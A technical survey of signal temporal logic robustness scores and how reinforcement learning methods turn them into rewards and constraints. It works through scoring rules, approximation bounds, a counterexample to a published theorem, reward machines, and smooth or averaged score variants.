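# Signal temporal logic robustness as reward and constraint in safe learning

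## How a formula and a trajectory yield a robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as a robot's distance from a wall or the voltage in a circuit. A requirement like "reach the goal within ten seconds and never come within half a metre of the wall" is written as a formula. A fixed set of rules then computes a number, called the robustness score, from the formula and a record of what the system did. The score is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it failed, and its size indicates by how much. Engineers first used these scores to test circuits and control systems in simulation. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, have since adopted them to specify what the program should learn to do.

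Reinforcement learning usually models its setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the system passes through. At each step the learner receives a reward, a number that depends on the state. The learner searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards counting for less.

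A timed requirement with several parts is hard to express as a reward that assigns one number to each state. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) point out that if a drone must visit region A before region B, whether it should now head for B depends on whether it has already been to A, which its current position does not reveal. A designer who combines a bonus for nearing the goal with a penalty for nearing the wall also has to guess how much weight to give each, and with a poor guess, the drone can get a higher total reward by clipping the wall. *TGPO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to STL tasks, identifies designing suitable rewards as the key challenge in learning from temporal logic.

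A formula defines success, but a true-or-false verdict doesn't show how close a run came to it. Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010) illustrates this with the limit x ≤ c, where a value slightly above c and a value far above it both count simply as violations. Similarly, an event that occurs just after its deadline gets the same verdict as one that never occurs.

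### The language

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 by adding numerical inequalities to an existing logic of real time. In a later paper, they gave a typical requirement from circuit design: the absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

The basic unit is the predicate, an inequality f(x) > 0 on the current state x. "Distance to the wall exceeds 0.5" is a predicate with f equal to the distance minus 0.5. Larger formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators that carry a time window from a to b:

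- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every moment in the window.
- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at some moment in the window.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, "until": φ₂ holds at some moment in the window, and φ₁ holds from now up to that moment.

"Not", "and" and "until" are enough to define the other operators. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", "always φ" means "not eventually not φ", and "or" can be written using "and" and "not". Time windows are relative to the moment of evaluation, so operators can nest. For example, F[0,T] G[0,τ] φ means that φ holds throughout some interval of length τ that starts within time T.

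### The scoring rules

The rules for the score come from a small change to the rules for truth. Write true as +1 and false as −1. Then "and" is a minimum, "or" is a maximum and "not" is a change of sign. "Always" amounts to a long chain of "and" across time and "eventually" to a long chain of "or", so they are a minimum and a maximum too. Donzé and Maler keep all of this and change only the bottom layer, where a predicate contributes the margin f(x) in place of its sign. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the score of φ at time t, the rules are:

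| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate f(x) > 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | for each t′ from t+a to t+b, take the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁, ·) between t and t′; the score is the largest result |

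Papers differ on details, such as whether a margin of exactly zero counts as true, but the basic scheme is still in use. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) starts from the same grammar and the same kind of recursive score.

A robot moves for five steps. Its distance to the goal must fall below 1 in at least one step, and its distance to the obstacle must exceed 0.5 in every step. The formula is F(1 − goal distance > 0) and G(obstacle distance − 0.5 > 0), where F means "at some step" and G means "at every step", both over steps 0 to 4.

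| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal distance | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Goal margin | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Obstacle distance | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Obstacle margin | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

"Eventually" takes the largest goal margin, 0.6 at step 4. "Always" takes the smallest obstacle margin, 0.3 at step 2. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the whole run scores 0.3. If the robot had passed the obstacle at a distance of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the score would have been −0.1. Small changes to any of the other nine distances leave the score at 0.3, which matters once a learner is trained to raise the score.

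The horizon of a formula is the length of trajectory needed to decide whether it holds. A predicate has horizon 0. An "always" or "eventually" with a window ending at b adds b to the horizon of the formula inside it, "and" and "or" take the longest horizon of their parts, and "not" leaves the horizon unchanged. Aksaray and colleagues give the example of a ten-minute mission in which a system must visit both A and B in every three-minute window. The inner part, "A within three minutes and B within three minutes", has horizon 3. An "always" over minutes 0 to 7 surrounds it, so the whole formula has horizon 10. One of their two sample signals satisfies the formula with a score of 0.35, and the other, which misses B in the first three minutes, scores −1. No signal can score above 0.5, because A covers the values between 5 and 6 and its middle is only 0.5 from either edge.

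Until the horizon has passed, the score can only be bounded, which makes it awkward to use with algorithms that expect a reward at every step. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses the robustness interval from online monitoring, which encloses every score that an unfinished run could still reach. After step 2 of the robot example, the obstacle margin has fallen to 0.3, so the final score cannot exceed 0.3. The best goal margin so far is −1, and the obstacle margin cannot drop below −0.5 because distances are never negative, so the final score cannot be below −1. A simulation can stop early once its interval lies entirely above or entirely below zero. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2017) found that online monitoring of computationally demanding simulations saves far more computation than it adds.

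### What the score approximates

The idea of a numerical margin for a whole temporal formula predates the STL version. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) worked with metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL whose basic propositions are regions of the state space. They began with two signals that both satisfy "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within two time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but a little bounded noise makes the other violate it.

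To measure the difference, they took the distance between two signals to be the largest gap between them at any moment. A formula divides all possible signals into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. The robustness degree of a signal is its distance to the other side of that division, positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. Around the signal one can therefore draw a tube with that radius, and every signal inside the tube receives the same verdict. (Usage varies: Aksaray and colleagues, among others, apply the name "robustness degree" to the recursive score.)

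Computing the degree requires the set of all satisfying signals, and Fainekos and Pappas hold that nobody can compute or write down that set in continuous time. For a finite trajectory in discrete steps, one can in principle list every pattern of true and false that the predicates could show, keep the patterns that satisfy the formula, and measure the distance to the corresponding regions. Two predicates give 1,024 patterns over five steps and 2²⁰⁰ over a hundred. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) still describes the exact computation as intractable for most STL formulas.

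The recursive score avoids the search, and Fainekos and Pappas proved how it relates to the degree:

|score| ≤ |degree|

The two numbers never have opposite signs. A run that scores 0.3 therefore has a tube of radius at least 0.3 around it. A positive score proves satisfaction and a negative one proves violation, but a score of exactly zero proves neither, because a point on the edge of a region has margin zero whether or not the edge belongs to the region. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) gives the same bound for STL. When a satisfied formula contains only "and" and "always" above its predicates, the two numbers are equal. They are also equal in the robot example if the ten distances are treated as the signal, because the smallest change that spoils the run is a shift of 0.3 in the obstacle distance at step 2.

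The gap often comes from "or" in a formula. Suppose x stays at 0 and must, at every moment, lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the intervals cover −2 to 2, so x would have to move by 2 to break the requirement. But the rules compute the margin for each interval separately, and both margins are 1, so the score is 1. An extreme case is "x is below 1 or x is at least 1". No change to x can make this false, so its robustness degree is infinite, yet at x = 1 both margins, and therefore the score, are 0.

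Negating that formula gives a requirement that no x can meet, yet it also scores 0 at x = 1. The estimate is therefore usefully conservative only for runs that succeed, where it understates how much disturbance they can tolerate. For runs that fail, it understates how much must change, so a run far from success can score just below zero.

The theorem also assumes that each predicate is measured by the signed distance from the current state to the edge of a region, as in Fainekos and Pappas. In STL, however, the designer can choose any function f as the margin. For example, the predicate 10x > 0 scores 1 at x = 0.1, although a shift of 0.1 reaches the boundary. For a linear condition aᵀx ≤ b, the distance to the boundary is |b − aᵀx| / ‖a‖, so dividing by 10 corrects the score in this example.

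Donzé and Maler therefore guarantee only that the verdict stands as long as the values of the predicate functions change by less than the score. Their theorem doesn't cover changes in the state itself. Aksaray and colleagues state the guarantee for disturbances of the signal, which is sound for predicates like those in their example, such as s > 5, but would fail for 10s > 50. Designers can keep the geometric meaning by using signed distances as predicate functions, as Schön and Lindemann do for a fighter jet that must avoid a no-fly zone. The guarantee also holds in the robot example, because moving the robot changes its distance to any fixed object by at most the length of the move, so a score of 0.3 covers every displacement smaller than 0.3.

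### Margins in time

A tube around a signal allows for errors in value but not separately for errors in timing. Donzé and Maler drew three signals that satisfy "x becomes positive at some moment in the window". One is positive for most of the window, one has a brief spike, and one becomes positive just before the window closes. All three reach the same peak inside the window, so they have the same score, even though a slight delay would make the third violate the formula.

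They addressed this with a second measure, time robustness. For a predicate, it is how long the current truth value has lasted or how long it will continue, with a minus sign if the predicate is false. The same minima and maxima then combine these durations across the formula. The first duration limits how much a run can be delayed, and the second limits how much earlier its events can come. In the robot example, the goal predicate turns true at step 3 and the window closes at step 4, so the goal part of the formula tolerates a delay of one step.

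That delay reduces the spatial margin. When the run is one step late, the goal distances are 4, 4, 3, 2, 0.7, and the goal part scores 0.3 instead of 0.6. The run can tolerate a spatial disturbance of up to 0.6 or a delay of one step, but not both at once. Donzé and Maler already described this trade-off as a curve that gives the tolerable time shift for each spatial margin. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) calls their treatment of time an initial attempt because they neither analysed its properties further nor used it to design controllers.

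Schön and Lindemann define robustness as the set of best joint tolerances, the pairs in which neither number can grow unless the other shrinks. They dismiss earlier ways of combining the two numbers into one as heuristics. They also prove that a recursive version of their set, with minimum and maximum redefined for sets, can again underestimate the tolerances but never overestimate them. Time robustness has also been used in reinforcement learning. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) train policies to maximise the chance that a run tolerates a chosen delay.

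Donzé and Maler also introduced the score's sensitivity, which is its derivative with respect to a parameter of the system or the formula. In the robot example, raising the required clearance from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.2, a derivative of −1. Changing the goal radius slightly doesn't affect the score, because the obstacle clearance gives the smaller margin. Where two margins tie for the minimum, the derivative can jump, in which case only the left and right derivatives exist.

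The score takes little computation. A monitor starts with the predicates and works up through the formula, and the time it needs for "and" is proportional to the number of samples. "Until" was harder, and Donzé and Maler conjectured, but did not prove, that its time is bounded by the number of samples times the number that fit in the time window. Later algorithms compute the score for a whole formula in time proportional to the length of the signal.

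## Turning the score into step-by-step rewards

The robustness score is computed for a finished run, while most reinforcement learning algorithms learn from a reward after every step. Q-learning, the algorithm used in the earliest work on STL, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward still to come from taking action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. This update assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, and that the quantity to maximise is a sum, which can be split into the reward now and the rewards later.

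STL breaks both assumptions. The right action can depend on the past, as with the drone that must visit A before B. It can also depend on the time left. If a drone at x = 2 must reach x > 3 before a deadline, it should head straight there when one step remains, but at the start it has time to go elsewhere first. The score is also a minimum or maximum over time rather than a sum. In the robot example, the goal margins sum to −5.1, but only the largest, 0.6, counts.

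### The history-extended state

Aksaray and colleagues include past positions in the state. They restrict formulas to one outer "always" or "eventually" around an inner formula φ, and define the new state as the last τ positions, where τ is one more than the horizon of φ in steps. Each action drops the oldest position and appends the newest. They call this model a τ-MDP. The window is just long enough to score φ, and the score of the whole formula is the largest window score for "eventually" and the smallest for "always". In the ten-minute mission with three-minute windows, sampled once a minute, each state holds four positions.

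The number of states can grow from m to m^τ, which limits the method to small problems and short inner formulas.

### From a maximum to a sum

To get a sum, Aksaray and colleagues use the log-sum-exp approximation of a maximum:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^{βx₁} + … + e^{βxₙ})

The right-hand side is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β. For the five goal margins in the robot example, whose true maximum is 0.6, it gives 1.32 at β = 1 and 0.605 at β = 10. A minimum can be approximated the same way with the signs reversed.

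They then discard the logarithm and the factor 1/β, which leaves a sum with one term per step, and use each term as a surrogate reward. If r is the score of φ on the current window, the reward is exp(βr) for "eventually" and −exp(−βr) for "always". To maximise the satisfaction probability instead of the mean robustness, they replace r with 1 if φ holds on the window and 0 if it does not. They also drop the remaining time from the policy, although their deadline example shows that it can matter.

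They tested both objectives on small grids, where an agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and moved as intended with probability 0.93. In the easier test, it had to reach a corner region of a 36-cell grid within seven steps. After 1,700 training episodes, the two policies succeeded with probabilities of 0.999 and 1.000. The policy trained on robustness had a mean score of 1.497, against 0.523 for the other, because it tended to continue to the deepest cell of the region.

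The harder test had 16 cells. From every step between 0 and 12, the agent had to visit both region A and region B within the next two steps. Here τ is 3, and 676 three-step histories are possible. After 2,000 episodes, the policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula with probability 0.936, compared with 0.732 for the policy trained on the satisfaction probability.

Aksaray and colleagues attribute the difference to "partial credit". A window in which the agent almost alternates between A and B scores higher than one in which it doesn't come close, so training on robustness reinforces near misses. Both windows receive the same reward under the probability objective, and Aksaray and colleagues liken learning under it to a random search for a satisfying run. This comparison is slightly overstated, because their surrogate also rewards each individual window that satisfies φ. They report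 one trained policy per objective, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if training were repeated.

### Where the error bound fails

Theorem 4.2 in the same paper applies the approximation's (log n)/β bound to the policy. It states that a policy maximising E[g], where g is the sum of surrogate rewards, has a mean robustness within (log n)/β of the best achievable, and it makes the same claim for the satisfaction probability. The proof relies on the claim that such a policy also maximises E[log g], because the logarithm is an increasing function. This is true if every policy leads to one certain outcome, but outcomes in the paper are random, so E[log g] can rank policies differently from E[g].

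No published correction seems to exist, but simple arithmetic is enough to refute the theorem. Take an "eventually" formula with two time points, a score of −1 at the start, and β = 50. The agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble:

| Action | Score at the second time point | Expected surrogate sum | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Gamble | 2 with probability 0.1, otherwise −1 | about 3 × 10⁴² | −0.7 |

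The surrogate ranks the gamble higher, although the gamble violates the formula nine times out of ten. The theorem guarantees a mean robustness of at least 1 − (log 2)/50, or 0.986. Raising β makes the problem worse, because the loss the theorem allows shrinks while the exponential puts more weight on the best outcome. At β = 50, the gamble would still rank higher if its chance of scoring 2 were one in 10²¹.

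For "always", the surrogate is risk-averse. Suppose the start score is 2 and the agent can choose between a certain 0.1 and a gamble that gives 2 with probability 0.99 and −0.1 otherwise. The gamble has a mean robustness of 1.979, but the surrogate ranks the certain 0.1 higher because it penalises the rare violation heavily. This also contradicts the theorem, though many designers would make the same choice for a safety requirement.

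The probability version fails for a different reason. With "always", each violated window adds a penalty of 1 and each satisfied window adds almost none, so the learner minimises the expected number of violations. Suppose a run has eight steps after a safe start. One policy always violates the requirement at exactly one step, for a penalty of 1. Another has a 0.2 probability of violating it at all eight steps and otherwise never violates it, for an expected penalty of 1.6. The policy that never satisfies the formula therefore scores better under the surrogate than the one that satisfies it 80% of the time.

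Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, prove the same bound, also by dropping the logarithm. Wang and colleagues lengthen the window to cover delayed versions of a run, and claim that the surrogate's best policy converges to the true best policy as β goes to infinity. The eight-step example contradicts this too, because its ranking stays the same however large β gets. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) uses the same surrogate inside a constraint.

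The grid results don't depend on the theorem, because Aksaray and colleagues measured satisfaction directly in simulated runs. But their proof that Q-learning converges doesn't cover those runs either, because it requires learning rates whose sum is infinite, and the rates in the experiments, 0.95^k in episode k, sum to 19. The bound still holds for deterministic systems and policies.

### Replacing the history with a few numbers

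Later methods are designed to keep the useful part of the past without storing every position. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh change only the reward, not the state. They score the inner formula on a short segment of the run after each state, 15 steps long in a pole-balancing task and 100 in a quadrotor task. This gives each state its own feedback, whereas a whole-episode score would reward or punish all states equally. The policy still depends only on the current state, so it can't account for how much of a deadline has passed.

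Venkataraman and colleagues add a counter, which they call a flag, for each timed sub-formula. For "visit A within h steps", a visit sets the flag to its maximum and each step outside A lowers it by one increment. For "stay in A for h steps", the flag rises while the agent stays in A and drops to zero when it leaves. The flags and the current position are enough to evaluate the inner formula.

They repeated the A-and-B task on 36 cells. With τ = 5, the flag version had 900 states and trained in 18 minutes, while the τ-MDP took 290 minutes. With τ = 6, the flag version took 24 minutes, while the τ-MDP exceeded the software's memory limit. However, the flag version is less expressive because the flags handle only two layers of temporal operators.

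*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) adds one more flag, which records whether the outer "always" or "eventually" has held so far. The flag ends at 1 exactly when the run satisfies the whole formula. If the agent receives a final reward of 1 in that case, its expected reward equals the satisfaction probability, so the method needs no log-sum-exp and avoids the error in Theorem 4.2. But a single reward at the end doesn't reward partial progress, and the formulas are still limited to two temporal layers.

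Another kind of memory is a reward machine, a finite-state device that tracks progress through a task and issues rewards. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, the designer builds the machine by hand and uses STL formulas to trigger its transitions. A transition can fire when the interval of scores that an unfinished run could still receive lies above or below a chosen threshold. The paper recommends formulas with short horizons because the interval for a long-horizon formula is not very informative until near the end.

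In one of its tests, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. The cart earned 1 per step for staying upright, 2 once it had reached A, and 10 in B. Some trained policies stayed on the left and collected 2 per step. The designers then added a formula for being stuck, "at some step from 100 to 200, x is negative and remains so for 300 steps", and ended the episode when it held. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some had previously stalled around 800. The formula repaired a fault in the hand-chosen rewards, so the problem of picking the right weights remained.

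*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* drops the history and adds only the current time to the state. Before training, a separate algorithm computes a spatiotemporal tube, which is a region that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a tube with centre c(t) and radius R(t), the reward is proportional to R(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖, which is positive inside the tube and largest at its centre. In three robotic case studies, computing the tubes took about a minute or less, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour.

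This works for any formula if one can construct a tube for it, but it commits the learner in advance to one way of meeting the requirement. If a spacecraft may pass through either of two separate regions, the tube can follow only one of those routes. The reward also only encourages the learner to stay inside the tube. In a cart-pole test the cart briefly left its tube, and the paper leaves hard guarantees to future work. That test used a box-shaped tube, whose reward adds up the margins in each dimension. A state can therefore lie outside the box in one dimension and still earn a positive reward if it is well centred in the others.

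*TGPO* keeps the timing flexible. The task "visit A and visit B, each within 160 steps" leaves the order open, but fixing A at step 35 and B at step 120 turns it into a sequence of ordinary goals. The method samples such schedules, favouring those likely to succeed according to the learner's own value estimates, and trains a policy that takes the schedule as an input. The policy is rewarded for approaching the current subgoal, completing it and finishing the task, and is penalised for breaking a constraint such as "avoid the obstacle".

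*TGPO* succeeded in 86.46% of trials on a simulated quadrotor and 61.57% on a four-legged robot, while most of the other methods stayed below 10%. On a simple point-mass system, the τ-MDP was nearly as good, succeeding in 84.11% of trials against 87.53% for *TGPO*. In an ablation on the same system, success was 11.73% with the final robustness score as the only reward, even though the state included the time and progress flags. Adding the penalty for broken constraints raised it to 46.85%, and adding the distance to the current subgoal raised it to 84.59%. Although the final score could identify good runs, it gave the learner too little help in finding them on its own. *TGPO* is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and its decomposition excludes "or" and requirements of the form "always eventually".

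### Clocks as memory

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, derive the memory and the reward from the formula and allow any nesting of temporal operators. They translate the formula into a timed automaton, a device with a finite set of locations and a clock. After each observation, the automaton changes location according to which predicates hold and the time on the clock, and it may reset the clock. Their type of automaton can also split into copies. Every copy must succeed after an "and" split, but only one must after an "or" split, where the learner uses an extra action to choose which copy to follow.

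In their example, a system must eventually reach a region and, from then on, return within one time unit whenever it leaves. Once the system arrives, the automaton is in an accepting location. Each departure creates a copy of the automaton with its clock at zero. The copy moves permanently to an accepting location if the system returns in time, or to a rejecting one if it doesn't. The original stays in its location to detect later departures. The memory is therefore a list of clock readings and automaton locations, with no record of the system's past positions.

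The learner earns a small reward r for each step in an accepting location and nothing elsewhere. Each step in an accepting location multiplies later rewards by 1 − r, so a run that always stays in accepting locations earns r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + …, which equals 1. In other locations the discount factor is 1 − r², much closer to 1, so waiting there reduces later rewards only slightly. When the automaton splits on an "and", the copies divide the original's weight equally, and the reward at each step is r times the total weight in accepting locations.

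Robustness enters the reward through the predicates. The method treats each margin as a noisy measurement, so a state near a boundary counts partly as inside and partly as outside. In a worked example with r = 0.1, a position 0.1 inside the region counts as inside with probability 0.6. The other 0.4 counts as a departure; half of that stays with the original copy and half starts a new clock. The accepting location then holds a weight of 0.8, and the reward is 0.08. Positions deeper inside the region earn more, and computing the reward doesn't require a minimum or maximum over the whole run.

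They prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Returns below 1 are harder to interpret, because a run that ends with a tenth of its weight in a rejecting location has violated the formula but may lose only about a tenth of its return. The experiments used a fixed discount factor of 0.99 everywhere instead of the two factors in the theory, so the proof doesn't directly cover the trained policies.

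The test used five simulated environments, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In each, one scaled position x had to exceed 3 and later fall below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to the range −2 to 2 within 30 steps after each visit to a target. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and each method trained for 400,000 steps with five random seeds. All methods used the same standard learning algorithm. The baselines' reward was the robustness score, updated at every step. For memory, some baselines took the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x as input, and another used a recurrent network, which learns its own summary of the past.

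Without the deadline, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines everywhere except on one robotic arm, where they were competitive. With the deadline, it stayed at or near the optimum, while the baselines did much worse. A version without the noisy predicates satisfied the formula almost as often but generally with smaller margins.

One baseline had access to all 500 past values, so a lack of information can't explain its failure. But the methods differed in both memory and reward, and Bozkurt and colleagues didn't test their clock memory with the robustness score as the reward, so we can't tell whether the memory or the reward made the difference. They also used only generic baselines, leaving out flags and *TGPO* on the grounds that existing methods don't support arbitrary nesting.

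The memory list held at most 50 entries. Each deadline that starts can add one, and once the list is full, the machine discards new entries along with their weight, which permanently lowers the return. A formula with many overlapping deadlines could fill the list even if the policy meets every deadline.

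## What a learner does when it maximises the score

A designer can give an episode's robustness score as a single reward at the end, instead of splitting it into step-by-step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) does this for robot arms. Its algorithm runs the current policy several times, gives each run a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and refits the policy to the weighted runs. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update, which keeps the policy close to the runs already tried.

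They wrote their tasks in truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL). It uses the same kind of predicates and the same min-and-max score as STL, but it applies to finite runs of any length and makes time windows optional. Their example is a robot that must put a beer in the fridge. The designer wants the robot to open the door, put the beer on a shelf and close the door, but STL would require a time limit for each action. If a limit is too tight for the robot's hardware, the robot fails a task it could have done with more time.

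The first tests used a simulated arm with three joints and noisy velocity commands. In the easier task, the tip of the arm had to settle within 0.2 of a goal and avoid two obstacles. In the harder one, it had to visit three goals in order, without returning to any, and avoid three obstacles. Li and colleagues compared the robustness reward with two others. One was a discrete reward, which in the easier task gave 5 at the goal and −2 inside an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of distances, whose weights they chose by grid search. They trained with each reward using four random seeds. On the easier task, the distance reward did about as well as robustness. On the harder task, robustness did considerably better, and the discrete reward produced no useful policy.

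Li and colleagues compare the learning curves of every method by robustness, although only one method trained on it. They chose this measure because a positive score guarantees that a run met the specification, whereas the total of a hand-written reward gives no such guarantee. Still, part of that method's lead could come from larger margins rather than more frequent success, so a success rate would have been a fairer comparison.

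Li and colleagues counted successes on a physical robot, a Baxter that had to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the gripper to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, stay closed until it got there and stay open afterwards. Training took 80 iterations of 10 trajectories, each lasting about six seconds, with the toaster out of the way. The resulting policy succeeded in all 10 trials, while the hand-written reward failed to teach the robot when to open the gripper. They tuned that reward's three weights by hand because an exhaustive search on the robot was infeasible, so other weights might have worked. Ten successes in ten trials are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%.

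The score of a whole trajectory also suits planning. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) trained a neural network on random actions to predict a system's next state. At each step, an optimiser proposes many action sequences, the network predicts where each one leads, and the predictions are ranked by robustness score. The system takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. The average score over 30 runs was positive on simulated reaching, parking and cruise-control tasks. The method needs no surrogate reward, but the score covers only the steps in the plan, which ranged from 2 for cruise control to 50 for a car climbing out of a valley.

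### Masking and units

A minimum depends only on its smallest input. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the learner concentrates on the part that sets the score, which is the current bottleneck. In the toast task, for example, the toaster affects the reward only when the gripper gets too close to it.

When a formula requires several parts to hold, the worst part sets the score, so improving only the others does not raise it. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this "shadowing". Suppose a run violates five parts of a formula, each with a margin of −1, and a random change to the policy is equally likely to raise or lower each margin, independently of the others. The score rises only if all five margins rise, which has a probability of 1 in 32. A change that repairs four parts but slightly worsens the fifth lowers the score.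 The same problem occurs across time, because a single time step can set the score of a whole episode. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average based Robustness for Continuous Time Signal Temporal Logic*, call the effect across time "locality" and use "masking" only for hidden parts of the formula. Here, "masking" refers to both.

The units also affect which part sets the score. In the goal-and-obstacle example, the goal part scores 0.6 and the obstacle part 0.3, so the obstacle part sets the score. If the designer measures the obstacle distance in centimetres instead of metres, 0.3 becomes 30 and the goal part sets the score at 0.6. The run still satisfies the formula, but the learner now gains by moving deeper into the goal. The obstacle doesn't affect the reward until the robot is within 0.6 centimetres of the minimum clearance.

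In the pole-balancing task of Kapoor and colleagues, the cart must stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The score is the smaller of the two margins, and the position margin can never exceed 0.1. If the angle is measured in degrees, the pole can't affect the score until it leans more than 11.9 degrees. If the angle is measured in radians and the cart is at the centre, the pole starts to affect the score at about 6.3 degrees.

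Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's margins by hand to match the other predicates and left automatic scaling to future work. Choosing a scale, like choosing weights in a hand-written reward, means deciding how much clearance is worth how much progress. A badly chosen weight can make a violation increase the total reward, but multiplying a predicate by a positive number never changes which runs score above zero.

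### Smooth and averaged scores

Many researchers have replaced the minimum and maximum with functions that respond to all their inputs. Most of them work on trajectory optimisation, where an algorithm uses a model of the system to follow the derivative of the score. The minimum and maximum make this harder because they have corners where the derivative is undefined. Policy search of the kind Li and colleagues used needs only the value of the score, so smoothness matters less there, but masking affects both methods.

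The log-sum-exp maximum from the previous section is smooth, but it can give a positive score to a run that failed. Suppose "eventually" covers five steps, each with a margin of −0.05. At β = 10, log-sum-exp gives −0.05 + (log 5)/10, or about +0.11. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) defines a smooth score as sound if a positive value always means that the exact score is positive, and as reverse-sound if a negative value always means that the exact score is negative. Log-sum-exp is neither, because its maximum can be too high and its minimum too low. Under "always", five margins of +0.05 give about −0.11. *ScanSTL* (2026), a tool for computing scores in parallel, keeps its smooth functions separate from its exact evaluator, so a user can optimise a smooth score and check the result with the exact one.

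One repair is to subtract the largest possible error from the smooth maximum, as *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) does for "or". *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) instead uses a weighted average as the maximum, weighting each value a by exp(ka). An average can't exceed its largest input, and the log-sum-exp minimum never exceeds the true minimum. Any formula can be rewritten so that "not" applies only to predicates. The smooth score of the rewritten formula then never exceeds the exact score, so a positive smooth score proves that the formula is satisfied.

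However, a successful run can receive a negative score, because the approximate minimum can fall below the true one by up to (log n)/k for n inputs. This maximum error grows with the length of the episode. At k = 10, an "always" over 500 steps can understate the margin by 0.62. Raising k reduces the error but brings back the masking.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) defines a score whose sign still shows whether the specification is satisfied, but whose size no longer gives the margin. The method first scales all signals to lie between −1 and 1. If every part of an "and" is positive, it adds 1 to each part, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. Otherwise it averages the parts, counting positive ones as zero, so improving any violated part raises the score. "Or" mirrors these rules, and the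 temporal operators apply them across time steps. The table compares this score with the others on four small cases.

| Score | "Eventually", five steps at −0.05 | "Always", five steps at 0.05 | "And", parts 0.1 and 0.9 | "And", parts 0.2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Weighted-average maximum, log-sum-exp minimum, k = 10 | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
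| Arithmetic-geometric mean | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

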